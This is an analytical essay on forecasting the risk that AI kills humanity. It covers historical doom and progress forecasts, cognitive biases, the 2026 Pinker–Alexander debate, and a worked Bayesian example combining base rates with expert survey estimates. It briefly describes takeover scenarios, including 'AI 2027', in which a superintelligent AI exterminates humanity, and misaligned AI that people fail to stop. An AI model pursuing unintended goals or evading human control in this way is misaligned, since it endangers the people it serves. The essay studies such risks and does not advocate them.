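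Toynbee's dates show how much the theory depends on the person applying it. He put the breakdown of Greco-Roman civilization at 431 BCE, when Athens and Sparta went to war. That places Aristotle, Alexander the Great and the entire Roman Empire within a decline of about 900 years. The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl, who debated Toynbee on BBC radio in 1948, objected that Toynbee picked the examples that fit his pattern and ignored the rest.

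### Butterfield on Whig history

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the historian Herbert Butterfield found the same fault in stories of progress. The Whigs were the English party that had championed Parliament against the Crown, and historians sympathetic to them described the past as steady progress toward the liberties of their own day. These historians started from the present, looked for its origins, and sorted people in the past into those who had helped bring it about and those who had hindered it.

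Religious freedom, one of Butterfield's examples, grew out of a long conflict in which neither Protestants nor Catholics could get rid of the other. Martin Luther did not want it, and Protestants persecuted dissenters much as Catholics did. A Whig historian might still credit Luther with starting Europe toward it. Anyone who leaves out the conflict will think Europe had been heading toward toleration all along.

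Butterfield's complaint, which did not deny that life had improved, matters for forecasting. A history that includes only the events that led to the present will always seem to show progress toward it, and expecting that progress to continue then looks like common sense. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in war, surviving historians would have traced an equally smooth trend from the machine guns of 1914 through Hiroshima to the disaster of 1962.

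### Two histories of the twentieth century

A writer can support either story with true statements about the same hundred years.

| Choice | To show decline | To show progress |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1900–1945, with two world wars | 1954–2000, with no large war between great powers |
| Place | Cambodia, where about a fifth of the people died under the Khmer Rouge | Sweden, at peace since 1814 |
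| Measure | Nuclear warheads, which went from none to tens of thousands | Average life expectancy worldwide, which rose from about 32 years to 66 |

The choice of measure distorts forecasts the most, because none of the usual measures tracks the risk of self-destruction. Life expectancy, for example, reflects what normally happens to people, not the chance of something that has never happened. In October 1962, most measures of health and income were at or near their highest levels ever, and they would not have helped anyone foresee the missile crisis. The world wars can mislead forecasters in the opposite direction, because they were among the worst things people have ever done to one another, but neither came close to killing everyone. The dispute over war deaths depended on a similar choice between total deaths and deaths per head.

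### Failed forecasts on both sides

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, while new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests across Asia. The world's population has more than doubled since the book appeared. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964 and that an age of obesity followed instead.

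In 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. Simon won. In 2010, Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski checked the other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 60 percent of them. One decade of metal prices was therefore poor evidence for any general law about resources, though people still cite the bet as proof that pessimists lose.

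In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau predicted a strategic nuclear war and wrote, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it" (quoted in Mueller, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*). Morgenthau gave no date, but 47 years without such a war count heavily against a forecast made with such certainty.

Optimists have a comparable record of failed forecasts. Before 1914, many educated people thought war between the great powers had become obsolete, and they often cited Norman Angell's best seller *The Great Illusion* (1910). In 1913, the year before the First World War began, the American educator David Starr Jordan wrote that the great European war, always threatening, would never come.

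Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because a modern country's wealth lay in its trade and credit, which an invader would ruin by seizing them. Victory would therefore leave even the winner poorer. He did not say that war was impossible, and he wrote the book because he feared that governments still expected to profit from conquest and might go to war for it. The war bore out much of his economics. His readers added the false assumption that governments do not start wars that will ruin them. People who argue that nobody would start a nuclear war because nobody could win one are making the same assumption.

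Experts have also wrongly dismissed dangerous technologies. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told an audience that hopes of getting power from the atom were "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading about the speech in the newspaper, and the first atomic bombs exploded less than 12 years later.

### What psychologists have found

Stories of decline are easy to believe partly because people attend more to bad news than to good, a tendency psychologists call negativity bias. In 2023, Claire Robertson and colleagues analyzed about 105,000 headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown different readers different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the share of readers who clicked by 2.3 percent. Editors who want readers therefore have a reason to choose gloomy headlines whether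 or not the world is getting worse.

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called availability bias. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, participants thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. Reporters cover tornadoes but seldom cover asthma deaths.

*The illusion of moral decline* (2023), by the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, provides the best evidence on declinism. They collected 177 questions about whether morality was changing, which pollsters had asked roughly 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, most people said it was getting worse. People in dozens of other countries agreed. Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at surveys that had asked people about the present, such as whether others had treated them with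 respect the day before. Those answers should have worsened if morality had been falling for 70 years, but they barely changed.

Mastroianni and Gilbert think two ordinary biases produce the illusion of moral decline. Most of what people hear about strangers is bad behavior, which makes the present look bad. Bad memories also lose their emotional force faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. If they are right, people should not see a decline among those they know personally, or in the years before they were born, and in surveys they mostly did not.

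Answers could also have stayed flat because people's standards fell along with their behavior. Even if the result is right, it concerns everyday kindness, and technology can become more dangerous without people becoming less decent. The result therefore undermines only the argument that humanity will destroy itself because people are becoming worse.

Other experiments point toward complacency. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) let people learn about gambles by sampling the outcomes instead of reading the odds. A typical participant sampled each gamble about seven times, which leaves a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 10 percent chance of occurring. Participants who learned by sampling chose as though they gave rare outcomes too little weight, while those who read the odds tended to give them too much. Homeowners behave similarly when they buy flood insurance after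 a flood and let it lapse after a few dry years.

Films and novels have made nuclear war and AI catastrophe vivid, which should lead people to overestimate these risks. But people should also tend to neglect them, because nobody has lived through either. Psychologists have not measured which effect is larger for unprecedented events.

Steven Pinker, a leading defender of progress, emphasizes the first effect. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and an essay based on it, Pinker argues that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the results, so a probability for a very rare event mostly reflects the forecaster's confidence. The book adds that negativity and availability bias tend to inflate such estimates. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* found no mention of either bias in the passage Pinker cites for this claim. It also lists biases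 that work in the opposite direction, including what the philosopher Günther Anders called apocalyptic blindness, in which faith in progress leaves people unable to imagine that their history could end badly.

Each side can explain away the other's forecasts this way. A forecaster's bias is a reason to put less weight on the forecast, but it is not evidence that the opposite is true.

### Does a record of failed prophecy refute the next one?

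Mueller published his essay in September 2026, when news reports were citing a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. He writes that such fears are "hardly new". After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization. H. G. Wells thought the end of everything people call life was close at hand, and the American diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union was certain. Toynbee wrote that the war of 1939–45 "was not the climax of this crescendo movement". Similar warnings followed from Morgenthau and, in 1982, from the best seller *The Fate of the Earth*. After the Cold War ended peacefully, Mueller says, alarmists turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and then to AI.

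Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists a similar series of fears, from nuclear war through pollution, overpopulation and global warming to AI. CSIS calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that every one of them turned out to be mistaken.

Some of the entries in these series were not failed forecasts. As Mueller quotes it, *The Fate of the Earth* said that people would soon have to choose between ending everything and ridding the world of nuclear weapons. Mueller replies that neither happened, but governments have since cut the number of warheads by more than 80 percent, which is at least a partial choice. Toynbee's forecast looks wrong, but he set no date, so it could still come true. Global warming is still under way. Wells, Grew and Morgenthau failed most clearly, because they claimed to be nearly certain.

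Failures like these are good evidence about how reliable such forecasters are. Famous and learned people have often declared a catastrophe certain and been wrong, so a confident prophecy deserves less weight than the speaker's reputation suggests.

A forecaster who gives a warning no weight should keep the estimate of danger they had before it, not lower it. Suppose that estimate is a 1 percent chance of disaster, and that prophets sound the alarm before 90 percent of disasters but also in 60 percent of cases where no disaster follows. An alarm is then 1.5 times as likely if disaster is coming, so it raises the chance to about 1.5 percent. If prophets sounded the alarm equally often in both cases, the chance would stay at 1 percent.

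Failed predictions of disaster are evidence against a new one only if the earlier dangers resemble the new danger. Ehrlich was wrong because farmers grew more food, and Morgenthau because of deterrence, restraint, luck or some mixture of them. Better wheat has no bearing on whether people can control an AI system. Mueller offers one explanation that could apply to both failures, quoting a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If so, alarm may be part of what makes society decide, and dismissing new alarms because past predictions failed could make disaster more likely.

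A list of extinction prophecies will always have a failure rate of 100 percent, whether the prophets were foolish or had judged the odds well, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Humanity's survival can still be evidence that the danger was low, by the calculation applied earlier to 80 years without nuclear war. But a forecaster who has already counted survival in that calculation should not count it again because someone predicted extinction.

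This excuse does not cover famines and world wars, since many people would survive to credit whoever predicted them. In 1887, for example, Friedrich Engels predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would fight, followed by hunger, disease and the fall of dozens of monarchies. The First World War was larger than he predicted, and it brought down the emperors of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia. Mueller's list includes no successes like this one, so we cannot use it to estimate how often warnings of disaster come true.

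Mueller points out that Morgenthau could lose credibility because he was certain, whereas people who give a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade can say after ten safe years that they were "90 percent right". They would not deserve that much credit. They gave a safe decade a 90 percent chance, while someone who put the risk of extinction at 1 percent gave it a 99 percent chance. The safe decade therefore favors the lower estimate by 1.1 to 1, which is weak evidence against the pessimists.

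We can learn very little from a single forecast of this kind, but much more from a larger set. Suppose someone assigns a 10 percent chance to each of 30 unrelated disasters. If those estimates are right, the chance that none happens is about 4 percent. If each disaster had a 1 percent chance instead, the chance that none happens would be 74 percent. This test requires many forecasts of smaller events with fixed dates, which people who predict catastrophe seldom provide.

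### Pinker and Alexander, September to November 2026

The main recent argument about track records has been between Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. Pinker had long been skeptical of such scenarios. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that discussions of AI extinction are "unmoored from" several fields, including the history of technology.

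On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that debates reward clever lines and that bets should be over "verifiable predictions" instead of an audience's vote. He also stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered with a list of Pinker's own predictions. Alexander argues that Pinker doubted further progress at each generation of OpenAI's GPT language models, starting with GPT-2 in 2019, and that the next generation proved him wrong each time.

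The 2022 example comes from an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Critics had caught GPT-3 in silly mistakes, such as failing to work out that two trophies plus one makes three. Alexander expected larger models to stop making them. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it," because he thought more training data could not make up for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Pinker's doubt was wrong, although he gave no probability.

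The 2023 example is weaker. Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023) reports that Pinker asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and that it could not tell. Asked about the future, he said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve." Alexander quotes only the first half. Progress since then has been exponential on one measure, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, so Pinker was wrong about the pace but right that AI would improve. In the same interview, he correctly expected better systems to make fewer blunders without eliminating them.

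Alexander's list, like Mueller's, is flawed because it leaves out the forecasts that came true. It still shows that Pinker repeatedly underestimated how far existing methods would go. Many others did too. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls that almost everyone, including most AI experts, failed to foresee the progress of neural networks after 2012. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was one of the few who foresaw it, but he also made predictions so precise that Aaronson doubted any of them rested on a sound method.

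These misses make it harder to trust Pinker's judgment that AI will not become broadly more capable than people. They are much weaker evidence about whether such an AI would kill anyone, a question on which neither man has a record. Pinker's case for safety rests partly on history. He told the Gazette that people who fear new technologies imagine the worst and leave out the countermeasures that others will develop. People did develop countermeasures for CFCs and air travel, but these took years or decades to arrive, and Pinker's record suggests that he may be overestimating how much time there will be to develop them for AI.

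In November, Pinker (2026) applied the question of track records to Alexander in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He presented "AI 2027" as a dated forecast of doomsday and noted that its authors had called 2027, then about six weeks away, the most likely year, though he granted that their median estimates were later. He also cited Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity.

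The forecast's most likely date for AI to reach superhuman ability was 2027, but its scenario puts the extermination in mid-2030, so human survival through the end of 2027 will not refute it. The most likely year can also have a low probability. If 2027 had a 20 percent chance and no other year had more than 15 percent, 2027 would be the best single guess but would still have an 80 percent chance of being wrong.

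Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire of the exchange. The phrase fairly describes where the odds come from. But "preposterous" is also a judgment of probability, and nobody can check how accurate it was because it has no number attached.

### Correcting for both stories

The remedy starts with choosing the measure and the date before looking at the outcome. Several current forecasts can be tested this way. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", now expects AI to match the staff of an AI laboratory in 2027. It also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a chance of maybe 20 percent that within a year, AI systems pursuing the wrong goals would stop people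 from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or side effects such as a major war. If life is normal in November 2027, the result will favor a forecast of 1 percent over Shlegeris's by about 1.2 to 1, and if it is not, the result will favor Shlegeris's by 20 to 1. Many versions of the disaster would leave survivors who could check the forecast.

When a test is vague, both sides can claim that the result proves them right. In the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people worried about AI reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine feared that they would otherwise keep announcing that the decisive moment was imminent. Naming the year in advance was a good idea, but Valentine admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". A reader who looks at mathematics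 will say that the situation has already changed, while one who looks at daily life may say that little has.

People can bet even on extinction if the pessimist is paid first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still around on January 1, 2030.

The next step in the correction is to count how often both optimists and pessimists were right and wrong. The table covers some of the best-known forecasts, along with Mueller's own *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), which argued that major war was becoming obsolete.

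| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels: a world war with millions of soldiers | 1887 | None | Right, after 27 years |
| Jordan: no great European war | 1913 | None | Wrong, after one year |
| Rutherford: no useful power from the atom | 1933 | None | Wrong, within 12 years |
| Ehrlich: hundreds of millions starve | 1968 | 1970s | Wrong |
| Morgenthau: unavoidable nuclear war | 1979 | None | Wrong for 47 years |
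| Mueller: major war is becoming obsolete | 1989 | None | Right for 37 years |
| Pinker: larger models will probably keep making the known blunders | 2022 | Next models | Wrong on the trophies |

Only two of the seven forecasts had anything like a deadline. The table also cannot show how often either side is right, because it lists forecasts that people remember for being strikingly right or wrong. Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from 284 political experts over about two decades, found that the experts most in demand with the media were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. A list of famous quotations is therefore likely to make forecasters in general look worse than they are. A fairer count would include every forecast from a source chosen in advance, such as one newspaper's 1979 issues.

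Finally, a forecaster should ask what people would have recorded if the opposite had happened.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | A famous prophecy, or no record if everyone died | A famous false alarm, or a prevented disaster that looks like one |
| Nobody warned | A famous case of complacency, or no record if everyone died | Nothing that anyone remembers |

If nuclear war had broken out in 1983, survivors would quote Morgenthau as having predicted it, and Mueller would have had no peaceful end of the Cold War to write about. But Morgenthau's 1979 argument would have been no better or worse. Forecasts like his belong in the count because either outcome would have left a record. The count should exclude forecasts of extinction, since no one would be left to record that they had come true.

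## Combining the evidence into a prior: a worked example

A forecaster who counts fairly still has several base rates to combine into one prior. The result depends on the event, the period, the reference classes, their weights and the rule for averaging the rates. This example estimates the chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years after someone first builds a system more capable than people.

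This event excludes catastrophes that leave survivors, and it also excludes a permanent loss of control to AI. The second exclusion matters a great deal because Freitas-Groff, whose base rates this example uses, estimated that AI would on average come to control 16 to 26 percent of the resources now available to people, far more than any of the averages for extinction. The 50 years also begin only once such an AI exists, so a forecaster estimating the risk over the next 50 years would have to allow for the chance that nobody builds one, or that someone builds it late.

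### Three reference classes and their weights

Three of Freitas-Groff's six classes are usable here. The class of governments and companies and the class of product defects measure something other than extinction. The class of current AI systems fits its data poorly, and its published geometric mean is larger than its largest estimate, which is impossible for any average.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Illustrative weight |
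|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 50% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 20% |
| Other feared extinction threats | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | 30% |

The weights are made up, but their order follows Freitas-Groff, who gives the species class the most weight. Other feared threats come second because they reflect how hard it is to kill everyone by any means. Inventions come last because the estimate based on them depends heavily on its starting prior.

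With arithmetic means, the prior is

0.5 × 6.69% + 0.2 × 3.94% + 0.3 × 0.00539% = 4.1%

The other method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. To take a geometric mean of two odds, we multiply them and take the square root. With unequal weights, we raise each to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

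0.00527^0.5 × 0.0286^0.2 × 0.00000365^0.3 = 0.00083

That is a probability of about 0.08 percent, a fiftieth of the first answer, from the same classes and the same weights.

### Why the two averages differ so much

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance and another gives it 0.1 percent. The arithmetic mean is 5.05 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 percent. If the second forecaster lowers the estimate to one in a million, the arithmetic mean drops only to 5.00 percent, but the geometric mean falls to 0.03 percent. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while a single very low estimate can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero.

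Some of Freitas-Groff's estimates are extremely low. In the species class, the two means differ by a factor of 13. For the share of resources that a newly capable species takes over, they are 5.99 and 0.0141 percent, which differ by a factor of more than 400 because the smallest estimate in that group is below one in ten billion. The class of feared threats includes a yearly chance of 10^−660 that the vacuum of space collapses, which has nothing to do with AI. If that estimate counted equally with the 15 other yearly estimates listed beside it, it would by itself push their geometric mean below 10^−41.

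A zero is worse still, since it makes the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff therefore replaces each zero with the next-lowest estimate. This is reasonable, but it makes the geometric mean depend on how small the smallest nonzero estimate is.

Errors in the data can affect the prior far less than the choice of averaging rule does. Freitas-Groff's summary gives 6.69 and 0.524 percent for the species class, but a more detailed part of the same document gives 8.24 and 0.907 percent. Using the higher pair would raise the priors in this example from 4.1 to 4.9 percent and from 0.08 to 0.11 percent.

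### When each average is defensible

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities instead of averaging the log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose a forecaster has several models and thinks that one of them is roughly right, but does not know which. If the true risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent, then by the rules of probability the overall risk is the arithmetic mean, 5.05 percent.

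Averaging odds can also break those rules. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and each of three experts gives a different candidate a 50 percent chance and the other two 25 percent each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every candidate 32.5 percent, which adds up to 97.5 percent. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each candidate a third, which adds up to 100 percent.

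The geometric mean makes more sense when each number is a forecaster's full judgment and the more extreme forecasts come from people who know more. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who each look at an unfolding event at a random time. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities. The commenter added that averaging log odds also does better on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Those questions had answers, so we can see that the people who gave extreme forecasts often had good reasons, but nobody can check that for AI extinction.

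If experts have independent evidence, neither average is right. Suppose everyone starts at 10 percent, and two experts each find separate evidence that raises their estimate to 25 percent. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by nine, to 1:1, so the combined estimate should be 50 percent, higher than either expert's.

Reference classes are more like rival models than well-informed experts. The very low numbers in the species class come from choices such as dividing human-caused extinctions by all 450 primate species, not from inside knowledge of AI. That favors the arithmetic mean for this example. But the arithmetic mean has its own weakness. Each class's risk multiplied by its weight sets a minimum for the prior. Giving 50 percent weight to a class with a 6.69 percent risk produces a prior of at least 3.3 percent,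 however low the other classes are. A forecaster who assigns that weight therefore has to believe there is a 50 percent chance that this class is the right guide.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion about medians. It uses a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke AI catastrophe into six steps, such as whether anyone will build powerful planning systems and whether people will fail to stop them. Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5 percent. As the model adds uncertainty to each step, the median falls to about 0.75 percent. The mean, which is the right figure for how likely the catastrophe is, hardly changes because a few very high results offset the many low ones.

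### Skeptical and alarmed weights

A skeptic might think that extinction is very hard to cause by any means and that mammoths are a poor model for people. An alarmed forecaster might give no weight to asteroids and exploding stars because AI, unlike them, could act on purpose. The table shows the prior for both. The weights are again invented and are listed in the order species, inventions, other threats.

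| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical (20, 10, 70) | 1.7% | 0.004% |
| Central (50, 20, 30) | 4.1% | 0.08% |
| Alarmed (80, 20, 0) | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The result is the whole range from 0.004 to 6.1 percent, a factor of about 1,600. Someone who accepts the case for the arithmetic mean can narrow it to between 1.7 and 6.1 percent. Freitas-Groff used all the extinction classes and different weights, got overall means of 3.75 and 0.032 percent, and concluded that different ways of combining the classes give anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

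The prior could be even higher than 6.1 percent, since a forecaster who relies only on the count of extinct large-animal genera would start from 67 percent.

### Mixed periods and double counting

All the inputs must cover the same period before a forecaster averages them. If one source gives a small risk per year and another gives the risk per century, their figures will differ about a hundredfold even if the sources agree on the underlying risk.

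Scaling a risk estimate by the number of years works only if the risk is small and spread evenly over time. Freitas-Groff's estimate for threatening inventions is 3.94 percent in the first 50 years and 3.63 percent in the first ten. Dividing the 50-year figure by five would give 0.8 percent for ten years, less than a quarter of the published number. Nearly all the estimated risk falls in the first ten years because the calculation treats each invention as a single gamble.

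Double counting is harder to spot. Nuclear weapons and engineered germs can be counted both as past inventions and as feared extinction threats, so the fact that neither has wiped out humanity can lower the prior twice. Arguments can also be counted twice. The species class already rests on the argument that more intelligent beings tend to displace weaker ones, so a forecaster who gives that class half the weight should not raise the prior further because the same argument sounds convincing.

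*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* warns against simply tallying the arguments on each side, since they usually share assumptions. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 percent and hears two arguments, each strong enough to multiply the odds by 5. If the arguments are independent, together they multiply the odds by 25 and raise the estimate to 11 percent. If the second just restates the first, the estimate should rise to only 2.5 percent.

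### What arguments about AI must supply

To include evidence about AI itself, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule in odds form, as with the 80 years without nuclear war:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AI will cause extinction than if it will not.

Suppose the prior is 0.5 percent, close to the geometric mean for the species class. Moving from there to an estimate of 10 percent means going from odds of 1 to 199 to odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 199/9, or about 22 to 1.

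| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.004% (skeptical weights, geometric) | 2,900 to 1 |
| 0.08% (central weights, geometric) | 130 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 22 to 1 |
| 4.1% (central weights, arithmetic) | 2.6 to 1 |
| 6.1% (alarmed weights, arithmetic) | 1.7 to 1 |

A ratio of 22 to 1 requires strong but not extraordinary evidence. Evidence would reach it if it appeared in 88 percent of the worlds where AI kills everyone and in only 4 percent of the others. A single incident is usually much weaker evidence. Suppose something like the Hugging Face attack would happen by 2026 in 90 percent of the worlds that end in extinction and in 60 percent of those that do not. The ratio is then 1.5 to 1, which raises a prior of 0.5 percent to 0.75 percent. It would take eight independent pieces of evidence that strong to reach 10 percent. These percentages are also invented, and the 60 percent is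 the more important one. People who think the attack was a routine failure of a careless test should expect such failures in safe worlds too.

Evidence can also lower the estimate. Finding a reliable way to check what an AI system is trying to do would lower a prior of 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent if that discovery were five times as probable in safe worlds as in unsafe ones. Rapid progress in AI should not raise this prior much, because the definition already assumes that someone has built a system more capable than people.

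Some arguments about AI produce complete estimates, which a forecaster cannot simply multiply by a prior. When reviewers put their own numbers into Carlsmith's six steps, the median result was 9.15 percent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* combines such estimates with historical comparisons by weighting the two, and participants in a workshop on the model suggested equal weights. Weighting 9.15 and 4.1 percent equally gives 6.6 percent. This is a rough illustration, because Carlsmith's catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human power and his steps include whether anyone builds the systems.

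### What forecasters and experts estimate

The largest forecasting contest on these questions ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters had excellent records on earlier questions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their estimates. Hadshar reports, in a summary produced with the institute, that the median superforecaster gave a 2.13 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100. The median AI expert gave 12 percent. For extinction, which included any fall in population below 5,000, the median was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts.

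The institute could not reward people for accurate forecasts about 2100, so it rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, the median estimate for extinction was 0.24 percent. But that fifth was only five people, and being good at predicting other people's answers may not make someone good at forecasting events as far off as 2100.

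After the contest, the institute asked many of the participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or to change the world as much, would exist by 2070. This assumption is closer to the event in the worked example. Under it, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among AI experts. To reach 1 percent, a superforecaster who began at the arithmetic prior of 4.1 percent must have judged the evidence about AI as favoring survival by about 4 to 1, while one who began at the geometric prior of 0.08 percent must have judged it as favoring extinction by about 12 to 1. Opposite judgments of the evidence can therefore produce the same final estimate, which is a good reason for forecasters to publish their priors.

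The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later study with 22 participants, reports that a group of concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while a skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Their odds differed by a factor of about 200. The choice of weights and averages in the worked example makes an even larger difference, so two people could disagree that much without disputing any fact about AI.

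The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a survey in May and June 2026, which closed a month before the Hugging Face attack. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. These figures are for catastrophe only. In 2022, the experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If that ratio still held, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would imply about a 2.5 percent chance of extinction.

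In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was 5 percent for human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 10 percent when the question specified that people had been unable to control advanced AI. The second question describes a narrower event, which cannot be more probable than the broader one, so the gap suggests that many answers were not firm estimates.

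| Outcome | Who | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies | Superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| | AI experts, 2022 | By 2100 | 12% |
| | Experts, 2026, slow progress | By 2100 | 2% |
| | Experts, 2026, rapid progress | By 2100 | 10% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Skeptical group | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| | Concerned group | By 2100 | 20% |
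| Extinction or severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | Mostly unspecified | 5–10% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| | AI experts, 2022 | By 2100 | 3% |
| | Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Next ten years | More than 10% |

Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, gave that estimate in September 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and describes the 10 percent as the risk without proper safeguards. His estimate is far more pessimistic than the experts' 12 percent from 2022, because it covers extinction instead of catastrophe and ten years instead of 78. Those experts put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1 percent.

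We can also compare Hubinger's estimate with a ten-year version of the worked example. With the central weights, Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means for the first ten years give a prior of 1.5 percent. Raising that to 10 percent takes evidence with a ratio of about 7 to 1 if someone builds superhuman AI at the start of the decade, and stronger evidence if they build it later.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public will take such a number as an expert finding, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. This is a fair warning about how much authority the number has. An estimate would be more useful if it included the prior, the period it covers and the likelihood ratio assigned to the evidence, so that critics could say which of them is wrong.
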